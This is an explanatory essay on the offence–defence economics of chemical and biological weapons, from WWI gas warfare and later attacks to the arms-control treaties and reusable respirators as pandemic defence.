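On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, and the wind carried it over French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, estimates that the gas killed more than 1,000 men and injured about 4,000 within minutes. The survivors fled, leaving a gap about four miles wide. But the German command had not expected much from the new weapon and had no large force ready to send through. The Germans gained about three miles in the battle that followed, and the stalemate resumed.

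The first British masks, issued in May 1915, were pads of treated cotton that gave little protection. A treated hood followed in June. In December the Germans began using phosgene, a more dangerous gas than chlorine, against the British. The death rate among gas cases at British casualty clearing stations rose from 3.6 per cent that month to 19.6 per cent by August 1916, according to the historian Edgar Jones in an article reprinted by the Western Front Association (2022). The small box respirator, a mask with a tube leading to a separate filter, gave reliable protection against both gases. All British troops had one by January 1917.

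In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and eyes as well as the lungs and stays dangerous for days. A mask could usually save a soldier's life but could not keep him out of hospital. The British had about 14,300 casualties from mustard gas in the first three weeks. Jones gives the official figures for British gas cases in France:

| Period | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Share who died |
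|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–17 | 71,942 | 3,226 | 4.5% |
| 1918 | 113,764 | 2,673 | 2.3% |

Gas use rose from 3,870 tons in 1915 to 65,160 tons in 1918, yet fewer British soldiers died of it in 1918 than in the previous three years combined. Better treatment helped, and mustard gas killed a smaller share of its victims than phosgene. But masks also had the usual advantage of a passive defence, because an army needs one per soldier however much gas the enemy uses.

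### How reliable are the casualty figures?

Gas caused about 1 per cent of British deaths in the war. It caused a much higher share of casualties among American troops, who did most of their fighting in 1918. According to a newspaper report, *Poison Gas One of Most Humane Weapons of War*, the US Surgeon General counted 74,770 gas cases among 274,217 American casualties, or 27 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the gas cases died, compared with 23 per cent of the men hit by shells or bullets. Some historians suspect that many of the American gas cases were malingerers, which would make gas look less deadly than it was.

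Fitzgerald gives 1.3 million gas casualties for all countries and about 90,000 deaths, roughly 1 per cent of the war's dead. But 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* finds dependable data for only France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which together had 496,000 gas casualties. More than 60 per cent of the world total therefore comes from much rougher estimates, mostly for Russia.

Even the French records are weak. Zoghlami (2021), in *Franco-British Responses to Chemical Warfare 1915–8*, quotes army figures that attribute 22 per cent of French casualties to gas in both 1915 and 1916, 15 per cent in 1917 and 19 per cent in 1918. The figures for 1915 to 1917 are only army estimates. All four are hard to reconcile with the usual totals of 130,000 to 182,000 French gas casualties, which would be only 2 or 3 per cent of all French soldiers killed or wounded.

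### Did gas win ground that lasted?

Armies hoped that gas would break the trench lines and let them move again. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* concludes that gas did not do this, although it became important in individual battles. The British first used it at Loos in September 1915. A German officer there said that his men panicked, and that without gas the British would have had no chance of taking his trenches. But elsewhere on the front the gas drifted over the British and injured more than 2,600 in three days. The British had 59,000 casualties in three weeks and did not break through.

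Gas worked better against armies with poor masks. It helped the Germans take Riga from the Russians in September 1917 and break the Italian line at Caporetto in October. They held Riga until after the armistice, and Italy needed a year to recover the ground it had lost. Both attacks also relied on surprise and skilful artillery, so it is hard to say how much gas contributed. In the spring of 1918 the Germans fired millions of gas shells at the well-masked British and advanced up to 40 miles, but they lost all this ground by the autumn.

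Gas was also useful for holding ground. German troops contaminated land with mustard gas in 1918 to slow the Allied advance. An army that kept moving suffered less from gas than one in trenches. Joseph Toubert, a French medical officer, found that gas caused 3 per cent of one army group's casualties during its rapid retreat in March 1918 and 8 per cent during another in June. When the front stood still around Kemmel in April and May, gas caused 40 per cent.

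### What protection costs

Masks are cheap, but suits that protect the skin are expensive. British researchers in the First World War knew that a thick, coated suit could stop mustard gas, but soldiers could not march and fight in one. Modern suits are lighter, but they wear out. Many U.S. soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War wore a suit that the Department of Defense rated for 30 days of wear, or 24 hours once contaminated, and they never reused a contaminated suit.

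Suppose a suit costs $300 and 100,000 soldiers are within range of a gas attack, so replacing every suit costs $30 million. The army must do this every month if the enemy only threatens to use gas and soldiers wear their suits all the time, and every day if the enemy contaminates all the soldiers daily. Iraq did not use gas in 1991, but its opponents still had to prepare for it. American commanders let soldiers wear suits beyond the official limit because replacements were scarce.

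Lost fighting power can be even more expensive. The Department of Defense lists results from army exercises in full protective gear, including these:

- Tasks that need nimble fingers took 1.5 to 3 times as long.
- Rifle accuracy fell by 15 to 19 per cent.
- The share of shots fired at friendly soldiers rose from 5 to almost 20 per cent.
- Attacks took twice as long and needed nearly twice as many soldiers to succeed.

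If an attack that normally takes 500 soldiers needs 1,000, and each soldier costs $100,000 a year, the extra 500 cost $50 million a year. Suits for all 1,000 cost only $300,000 in total.

Performance losses were much smaller in one large exercise. *Ground-Force Performance in Chemical Protective Posture in a Battalion-Size Field Exercise* (Meselson, 1991) summarises 40 mock battles between tank-heavy forces in Texas. A battalion's offensive operations took an average of 52 minutes in ordinary uniform and 51 in full protective gear, while its defensive operations took 33 and 39 minutes respectively. Evaluators rated 93 per cent of other movements adequate in ordinary uniform but 81 per cent when the soldiers wore masks. The brigade commander thought closed tank hatches had hampered his men much more than the suits had.

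The weather probably explains part of the difference. The temperature in Texas never rose much above 29°C, and many of the soldiers were in vehicles. *Effects of wearing protective chemical warfare-combat clothing on human performance*, a review of military studies, found that heat stress seriously reduced performance. In most field studies, enough soldiers dropped out that many crews could no longer operate. Training helps, but it takes time and money. Most of the soldiers in Texas had trained in full gear for no more than five hours a month.

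Full protective gear also seems to hamper soldiers more when they attack than when they defend. In the exercises listed by the Department of Defense, it reduced their rate of fire by 40 per cent in attack and 20 per cent in defence. If gas forces both armies into suits, the attacker may lose more effectiveness. Gas can therefore help the side defending territory even when it costs less to use than to protect against.

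Mustard gas also kept surviving casualties out of action. It injured about 120,000 British soldiers, and Zoghlami puts the average recovery at 46 days. That is about 5.5 million days, equivalent to 15,000 men absent for a year. J. E. Mills of the US Chemical Warfare Service estimated that a ton of mustard gas caused about 29 casualties, one of them fatal, according to *Why Didn't WW2 Germans Use Poison Gas in World War Two*. If the other 28 each took 46 days to recover, a ton of gas killed one soldier and took away about three and a half years of other soldiers' time. Mills was arguing that gas was a humane weapon, so he had a reason to stress how few people it killed.

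Fear added to the losses. Charles Wilson, a British medical officer, believed that most of the men who left the front as gas cases in 1917 were simply frightened. In February 1918 one soldier's sore throat set off a panic in a working party of 105 men, although there had been no shelling and no one had seen any sign of gas.

### Soldiers and civilians without masks

Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 2,500 tons of mustard gas and nerve agents between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*. It used most of this against Iran. Iranian troops had little training and poor masks, and early Iraqi gas attacks easily broke up their massed infantry assaults, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. Iraq was then mainly on the defensive; the Bulletin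 of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024) dates Iran's main counteroffensive to 1982–86. In April 1988 Iraq used gas in its own attack and recaptured the Faw peninsula in less than two days.

Iran claimed 1,200 dead and 5,000 wounded from gas by March 1984, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War (7)* (2018). Totals for the whole war are very uncertain. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, gives about 100,000 casualties and 20,000 deaths, but puts question marks beside both numbers. The Trench says that gas caused only a small share of Iran's battle casualties, but that fear of gas attacks on cities helped to demoralise the country.

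In March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas. Iran reported 12,500 casualties, including more than 5,500 deaths, and a Kurdish researcher later concluded that at least 3,200 residents were known to have died, according to The Trench. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, caused about 3,600 casualties and between 400 and 1,400 deaths, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility.

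| Target | Casualties | Deaths | Deaths as a share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| British troops, 1918 | 113,764 | 2,673 | 2% |
| Iranian troops, to March 1984 | 6,200 | 1,200 | 19% |
| Halabja, 1988 | 12,500 | 3,200–5,500 | 26–44% |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 3,600 | 400–1,400 | 11–39% |
| Tokyo, 1995 | about 5,500 | 14 | 0.3% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to the value of protection, because the attackers used different gases and the people counting defined casualties differently. Many of those who went to hospital in Tokyo had mild symptoms or were only worried. Still, except in Tokyo, the death rate was far higher among people with little or no protection.

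Chemical attacks caused only a small share of the deaths in the Syrian war. The Syrian Network for Human Rights has counted about 1,500 deaths from them, while the United Nations estimates that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years. But gas made it much harder for people to shelter, because the basements that protect them from bombs are dangerous in a gas attack. During the First World War, the French authorities told civilians near the front to go upstairs if gas came, where they would be more exposed to bombardment.

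Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group, carried out the Tokyo attack on 20 March 1995 by releasing sarin on five underground trains. It had thousands of followers, trained scientists and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. It spent $30 million on chemical weapons, by a common estimate. Its sarin attacks killed 22 people, including eight in an earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto, so it spent about $1.4 million per death. By comparison, the London bombings of July 2005 killed 52 people and cost less than £8,000, according to the British government's official account.

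Gas was therefore an expensive way for Aum Shinrikyo to kill people. It may have been better value for causing fear and forcing others to spend money. Thousands of people went to Tokyo's hospitals, and the US Congress responded in 1996 with a programme to train emergency workers in 120 American cities.

Masks for civilians are affordable if a government expects an attack. Britain had handed out about 38 million by the autumn of 1938, when many people feared gas raids. But passengers on an underground train have no warning and do not carry masks. Masks can also be dangerous to untrained people. Israel gave them to its population before the 1991 Gulf War, and several people suffocated while wearing them, although none of the missiles Iraq fired at Israel carried gas.

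### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The main European powers had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but hardly used it on the battlefield. (Nazi Germany did murder millions of people with gas in its extermination camps, where the victims could neither protect themselves nor retaliate.)

Historians usually emphasise deterrence. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but not its possession, and many countries reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. In July 1944, when V-1s were falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it because Germany could retaliate and because they doubted gas would be decisive. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but an expert wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

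Deterrence is not a complete explanation. In 1940 Britain planned to use gas against German troops if they landed on its beaches, even though Germany could have retaliated. By early 1945 Hitler had little left to lose, yet he did not use gas on the battlefield.

Armies and many civilians also had masks, so a first attack would have achieved much less than at Ypres. Many officers doubted that gas was useful, and the British official historian James Edmonds later wrote that it had "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Commanders who wanted fast advances did not want to send their troops through contaminated ground, and the German army relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect.

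Japan did use gas in China, where few soldiers had masks and the government could not retaliate in kind. This fits both deterrence and preparedness as explanations for restraint, so it cannot show which mattered more. The British advice of 1944 suggests that the two worked together. If the enemy is well protected, gas offers so little advantage that even a moderate risk of retaliation is a good reason not to use it.

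### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members' weapons stocks and chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

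The United States spent about $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons, compared with a mid-1980s estimate of $1.7 billion. It had almost 28,000 tonnes, so destruction cost about $1.4 million a tonne. Any claim that gas is a cheap weapon should include the cost of safe disposal.

Destroying declared stockpiles did not end chemical warfare. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks, including one in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied.

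The most frequent allegations concern Russia's war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and tear gas, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW found tear gas in samples from the front but did not say who used it, and Russia denies the accusations. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said Russian use was widespread. By then Ukraine had reported about 9,000 attacks, and the Dutch defence minister directly linked at least three deaths to them.

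That number probably understates the military effect. The United States accused Russia of using gas to force soldiers out of fortified positions, where they are safer from drones and artillery. According to Fitzgerald, German commanders had the same use in mind in 1915.

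## Why are biological weapons said to favour the attacker?

A good gas mask also protects against germs, but only if people know when to put it on. Soldiers usually notice a gas attack within minutes or hours, whereas someone who has inhaled germs may feel well for days.

Biological weapons cause disease using bacteria, viruses or other organisms, or the poisons that some of them make. Some of these diseases, such as smallpox, spread from person to person and can reach people far from the original attack. Others, such as anthrax, almost never spread this way, so they harm only people exposed in the attack itself. Claims about the cost of defence are often true of only one of these two kinds of disease. Unless otherwise noted, the attacks considered here aim to kill or frighten people rather than take territory.

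### Koblentz's case for the attacker

*Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) gives the fullest version of this argument. It says the offence-defence balance strongly favours the attacker because causing casualties with disease is much easier and cheaper than protecting people from it.

A single attack could threaten a whole city. The World Health Organization estimated in 1970 that an anthrax attack could cause 200,000 casualties in a city like Boston, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later put the worst case at 3 million. No anthrax attack has come close to either figure. Koblentz pointed out on Rorotoko, a website about new books, that germs multiply inside the body, so an attacker needs only a small amount. This is true even of diseases that don't spread from person to person.

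The defender also has to prepare for many diseases. Most national programmes have concentrated on ten to fifteen agents (germs and poisons), and most defences work against only one. Koblentz estimates that developing a vaccine costs $300–400 million and takes eight to ten years, while turning a germ into a weapon takes two or three years. Developing vaccines against ten agents would therefore cost $3–4 billion, and an attacker could still use a different agent.

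The first sign of a biological attack may be people falling ill. Their early symptoms can look like influenza, so doctors may take days to recognise the disease. The delay harms people who could have had treatment sooner and, if the disease is contagious, allows it to infect more people. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and each case leads to two more until the authorities act, after which each case leads to an average of 0.8 more. If they act after four rounds of spread, about 9,500 people fall ill in total. If they act one round earlier, the total is about 4,700.

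A deliberate outbreak may also look natural, and the attacker can be far away before anyone falls ill, so the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent.

Two natural outbreaks of smallpox give an idea of how much a defender may have to do to contain a contagious disease. *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), a United Nations study by 14 experts, describes both. In New York in 1947, one patient started an outbreak in which 12 people fell ill and two died. More than 5 million people were vaccinated within a month, over 400,000 for each case. In Moscow in 1960, one patient started an outbreak of 46 cases, and 5,500 teams vaccinated 6.4 million people in a week. But both cities stopped the disease, and doing so cost far less than an epidemic would have.

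Koblentz also identifies weaknesses in biological weapons. A defender who learns which agent an enemy has can stock the right drugs and vaccinate people in advance, which is impossible with a bomb. The days between infection and illness leave time for treatment if somebody detects the attack. The attacker's advantage therefore depends heavily on secrecy.

### The one-dollar casualty

Writers on biological weapons often repeat the claim that causing civilian casualties costs $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Koblentz attributes these figures to the United Nations study, but adds that nobody knows the method behind them.

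He cites page 40, but that page describes diseases and gives no costs. The figures are also missing from the study's table of costs, a few pages later, and from its chapter on economics. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Terrorism*, the American writers Joseph Douglass and Neil Livingstone cited them in 1987 as a 1969 estimate for "a large-scale operation against a civilian population". Other writers say that experts gave the figures to a United Nations panel in 1969, which may be why the study is credited with them, but the original calculation has not been traced.

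The figures are also hard to interpret. Koblentz describes them as the cost of causing one casualty per square kilometre, while Douglass and Livingstone give the cost per square kilometre of causing casualties, however many there are. On the second reading, if half the people in an area become casualties, $1 per square kilometre equals 20 cents per casualty in countryside with ten people per square kilometre and 0.02 cents in a city with 10,000.

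The estimate seems to assume that civilians have no protection and that the weapon works as planned over a very large area. It cannot include the cost of developing the weapon, because a $1 billion programme would average almost $7 per square kilometre even if its weapons covered all the land on Earth. The figures also leave out defence. Even if they were correct, they would show only which kind of attack is cheapest, and a cheap attack can also be cheap to stop.

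The United Nations experts themselves estimated that a country would have to invest $5–10 billion over several years for a substantial nuclear capability, and $1–5 billion for either a chemical or a biological one. The New Zealand Press Association's *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind* reported the same ranges in July 1969. On these figures, a nuclear programme costs one to ten times as much as a biological one, rather than 800 times.

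The experts concluded that biological weapons were not a cheap substitute for other weapons. A country would still need an ordinary army, and a squadron of bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. But the experts thought a developing country could acquire a limited capability, and individual weapons would not require the full investment.

They estimated that protecting a developed country of 100–200 million people against chemical and biological attack would cost more than $15–25 billion, including shelters, detectors and medical aid, and warned that this would not guarantee full protection. The figure is at least 3 to 25 times their estimate for a biological programme. This supports the claim that defence costs more, but less strongly than the ratio suggests, because shelters are a passive defence and the same ones would protect against every enemy, however large its stock of germs.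 A country that already had fallout shelters could also adapt them at a modest extra cost.

Koblentz offers a more recent comparison, which he calls somewhat crude. American intelligence estimated in 1991 that Iraq's biological programme had cost $100–200 million. The United States then spent more than $250 million over six years vaccinating its soldiers against anthrax alone, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million had received all six injections. But the vaccine protects soldiers against anthrax from any attacker, not only Iraq, and Iraq never used its biological weapons in war.

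### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Some of his colleagues never accepted his guilt. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

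Nobody knows what the letters cost to produce. If the FBI was right, Ivins may have spent very little of his own money, because the army had already paid for his training, his equipment and his supply of anthrax. An outsider would have had to pay for much more.

Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia estimated in 2012 that decontaminating the buildings affected by the 2001 anthrax letters had cost about $320 million. If the letters cost $10,000, the cleanup cost 32,000 times as much. US federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, and came to more than $60 billion over the following decade, which is more than 6 million times the assumed cost of the letters.

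These ratios are a poor measure of what it would cost to stop a similar attack. The clean-up cost was part of the damage from the attack, and most of the $60 billion paid for protection against much larger attacks, some with contagious agents. Much of it also paid for research and public health work that helps against natural diseases. If someone had posted five more letters, the government would not have needed another $60 billion. The anthrax was not contagious, so more letters would have meant more buildings to clean and more people to treat with antibiotics, but no epidemic.

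However, the letters were extremely effective at making an opponent spend money. Investigators thought Ivins may have wanted to revive support for the army's troubled anthrax vaccine, on which he had worked, in which case the spending was the purpose of the attack.

### Why large programmes achieved so little

States with large programmes have found biological weapons hard to develop, which suggests that the weapons are not as cheap and effective as the one-dollar figure implies. The American programme began in 1943 and employed almost 4,000 people by the end of the Second World War, but it took many more years to produce weapons the armed forces considered reliable. Iraq worked on biological weapons for years before the 1991 Gulf War but had only crude ones by then.

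Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former weapons scientists, explains such results in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that most estimates count materials and equipment, which are easy to buy, and overlook tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Scientists often fail to repeat a colleague's experiment from a published description, even in an open laboratory. A weapons programme also needs different specialists to work together for years. Secrecy makes this harder, because people who could solve each other's problems may not be allowed to talk.

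Aum Shinrikyo, the wealthy group behind the Tokyo gas attack, also attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, none of which is known to have killed anyone. Its leaders valued loyalty above competence and demanded quick results, and its members made basic mistakes. *Living Weapons* (Koblentz, 2009) examines the obstacles that Aum and al-Qaeda met.

In 1984 another religious group, the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, did make many people ill. They contaminated restaurant food in Oregon to keep people from voting in a local election, causing 751 known cases of food poisoning but no deaths.

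Alarming forecasts followed despite these failures. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks several senior American officials and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. A government commission later thought it more likely than not that terrorists would soon use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticises such forecasts because policymakers had hardly analysed who the attackers might be, what they wanted or what skills they had.

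By December 2026 no terrorist group had killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. This is good evidence that such attacks are harder than the forecasters believed, but it does not show that the danger is negligible. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 2 per cent every year since 1995, 31 years without one would have been slightly more likely than not.

Koblentz accepts that the technical obstacles are serious, but thinks people with the right materials, skills and equipment can overcome them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many people have the skills. The letters suggest that one person inside a government laboratory may be more dangerous than a wealthy group outside one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from a limited number of programmes, and new tools may reduce the skill the work requires.

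The need for tacit knowledge changes the cost comparison because most of the attacker's spending comes before the first usable weapon. If each group spends $20 million and one in ten succeeds, the average spending per success is $200 million. A group that has succeeded, however, may be able to make a second weapon for much less. The need for tacit knowledge therefore makes biological attacks rarer, but it doesn't make each one easier to stop.

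### Is cheap damage useful in war?

Thomas Schelling called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons that nobody is interested in having". Even a weapon that works may be of little use to a general. Infected soldiers can still fight until they fall ill several days later, and the attacker cannot be sure how many will fall ill. Anthrax can also make land dangerous for years, which gives an army that wants to occupy a town good reason to avoid it. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990.

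A contagious agent could also spread back to the country that used it. Suppose a government expects an attack to kill 1 million people in an enemy country, but sees a 30 per cent chance that the disease will return and kill 500,000 of its own people. Its expected loss would be 150,000 people, even before any retaliation. Few governments would accept that loss for a disputed province. An attacker could try to vaccinate its population first, but a campaign of that size would be hard to hide and would warn the enemy.

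Japan is the only country known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war. Its army spread several diseases in China in the early 1940s. Estimates of the Chinese dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and nobody can reliably separate these deaths from those in natural epidemics. According to a Japanese prisoner, more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers also died in 1942 after entering an area their own side had contaminated. The attacks caused terrible suffering, but Japan did not win the war in China.

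Koblentz nevertheless rejects the view that biological weapons have no military use. He thinks they appeal to states and groups that want to overturn the existing order but are too weak to do so openly. They can harm people without destroying property, and they suit surprise attacks on a stronger opponent. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its weapons were for deterrence, but the inspectors found that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks.

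Biological weapons are much worse than nuclear weapons at deterring attacks on their owner. A country can show its enemies that it has nuclear missiles and still be confident that they will get through. But if it reveals which germs it has, its enemies can prepare drugs and vaccines, and if it keeps them secret, its enemies don't know there is anything to fear. An attacker that wants concessions has a similar problem, because making its demands known means giving up the protection of anonymity.

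The ability to do damage cheaply is therefore most valuable to an attacker who wants to kill, frighten or take revenge, and who either expects to stay hidden or does not fear retaliation. An attacker using a contagious agent must also not care whether the disease spreads to their own people. Very few people fit this description, but a defender cannot rule them out, and deterrence has little effect on them.

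### Why the United States gave up its programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. According to Koblentz, the government publicly justified the decision largely by saying that the weapons had unpredictable, uncontrollable effects and little military use.

Officials also had a reason that almost contradicts the public one, which was that biological weapons were destructive and fairly easy to acquire, so other countries might follow the American example. The United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence and mass killing. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anybody used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em". A cheap way to kill large numbers of people could have made a poor country much more powerful, but would have added little to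 American power. As the richest military power, the United States therefore gained from persuading everyone to give up such weapons.

There was also political pressure, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* connects the decision to growing criticism, at home and abroad, of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

The Soviet Union did not follow the United States in renouncing biological weapons. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a government study from the same month, reported that Soviet military documents expected the Western allies to use biological weapons in a war, and that the Soviet Union was preparing its defences. Many Soviet officials later assumed that the American renunciation was a trick.

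### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its members, who now number almost 190, promise not to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons. They may still study dangerous germs and produce them in small amounts for peaceful or protective purposes, such as testing a vaccine. The treaty has no inspection system to check that they comply.

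The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, even though it was one of the treaty's three official guardians, along with the United States and Britain. Estimates of the programme's workforce range from about 30,000 to 65,000. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

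The Soviet Union developed biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, which contradicts Schelling's claim that nobody would want biological weapons. Its programme used both contagious and non-contagious agents. But the work took decades and tens of thousands of people, so it is poor evidence that a small group could do the same cheaply.

Inspecting for biological weapons is harder than counting missiles. A plant that makes vaccines can use much the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a country does not need a large stockpile that inspectors could find. Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995, after four years of unusually intrusive inspections. In 2003 the United States and Britain made the opposite mistake, invading Iraq partly because they believed it still had such weapons when it did not.

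Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it was too weak to catch cheats and so intrusive that it would put commercial and military secrets at risk. That September The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant capable of producing biological agents and tested a Soviet-designed bomblet. The agencies called this defensive research, and Koblentz points out that the treaty does not define what counts as protective.

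Supporters of inspections reply that even a small chance of being caught may deter a government. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, a government could still expect to benefit from cheating unless the harm from being caught was more than nine times the gain from succeeding. Most countries have little use for biological weapons and would gain little by cheating, so weak inspections might be enough to deter them, but would be least likely to deter the few governments that want the weapons most.

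The Biological Weapons Convention has no agreed way to check compliance, so accusations go unresolved. The United States still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the United Nations Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation. The convention's support unit has about four staff, compared with roughly 500 at the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

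In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including how to verify compliance. The group was still meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He also warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making the weapons easier to obtain. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures should also cover threats to farming and equipment. The next conference to review the treaty is due by the end of 2027.

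## Can protection against biological attack be made cheap?

The usual argument that biological attack is cheaper than defence is based on the cost of vaccines. Koblentz puts this at $300–400 million each, so preparing for ten diseases would cost $3–4 billion. Other measures work against almost any germ that people breathe in, including one that nobody has seen before, so a government can buy them once instead of paying separately for each disease. These measures look surprisingly affordable on paper, but nobody has tried them on a national scale against a very deadly disease.

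### Vaccines are quick to design and slow to arrive

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccine research. But 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had been through large trials. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. Doctors found within months that some existing drugs helped, but the United States did not authorise Pfizer's new antiviral pill, Paxlovid, until December 2021.

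Poor countries waited longest for vaccines, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX, a vaccine-sharing programme, eventually delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries. CEPI's *Our impact* credits it with saving 2.7 million lives in the poorer of those countries.

Governments and drug companies have since adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having tests, drugs and vaccines approved and ready for mass production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested the goal in 2026. On 25 August, 100 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, cases were still rising, two vaccines were in the first phase of human trials, and no vaccine had been approved.

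Parts of the response were very fast. The Serum Institute of India made doses for the trials within two weeks of getting the materials, because it was adapting a vaccine design it already used for other diseases. Such designs blur the line between the two kinds of protection, since one factory and one network of trial sites can serve many diseases. But agreements to move blood samples across borders delayed laboratories, and researchers had little earlier data on this virus. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026), from the secretariat that monitors the goal, found that most products for other priority diseases were also stuck in the first phase of trials, and called drugs the critical gap.

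Even 100 days may be too long. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its first sequencing.

### Protection that does not depend on the disease

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt published the first full plan for coping without vaccines at the start of a pandemic. He forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a pandemic alone. He thinks published methods have removed much of the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the need for this knowledge the main obstacle to making biological weapons. If she is right, his number is far too high, but most of his plan would still help against natural pandemics.

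Esvelt proposes to delay attackers, detect outbreaks early and keep people from catching the disease. He gives priority to the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care, because a society can survive a long wait for a vaccine only if they keep working.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, estimates how long an airborne disease would take to infect half of the vital workers in the United States. It counts 16 million such workers and assumes that cases double every 3.43 days, the rate in the Chinese province of Hubei after its lockdown began in January 2020. Starting from one infection, it would take about 23 doublings, or 79 days. If an attacker infected 100 people at the start, it would take only 56 days. A vaccine that met the 100-day goal would reach the whole public about 130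 days after detection.

### What a reusable mask can do

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air. Its protection factor is the number of particles outside the mask for each one that gets inside, so with a factor of 100 the wearer inhales 1 per cent of them. These estimates come from *The four pillars*, an essay that develops a plan similar to Esvelt's.

| Type | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
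|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable respirator (N95) | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable rubber half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |

Reusable half-masks protect better than N95s for about the same daily cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that they also need only 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space taken up by the N95s they replace. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough to give 50 million essential workers one a day for less than 11 days.

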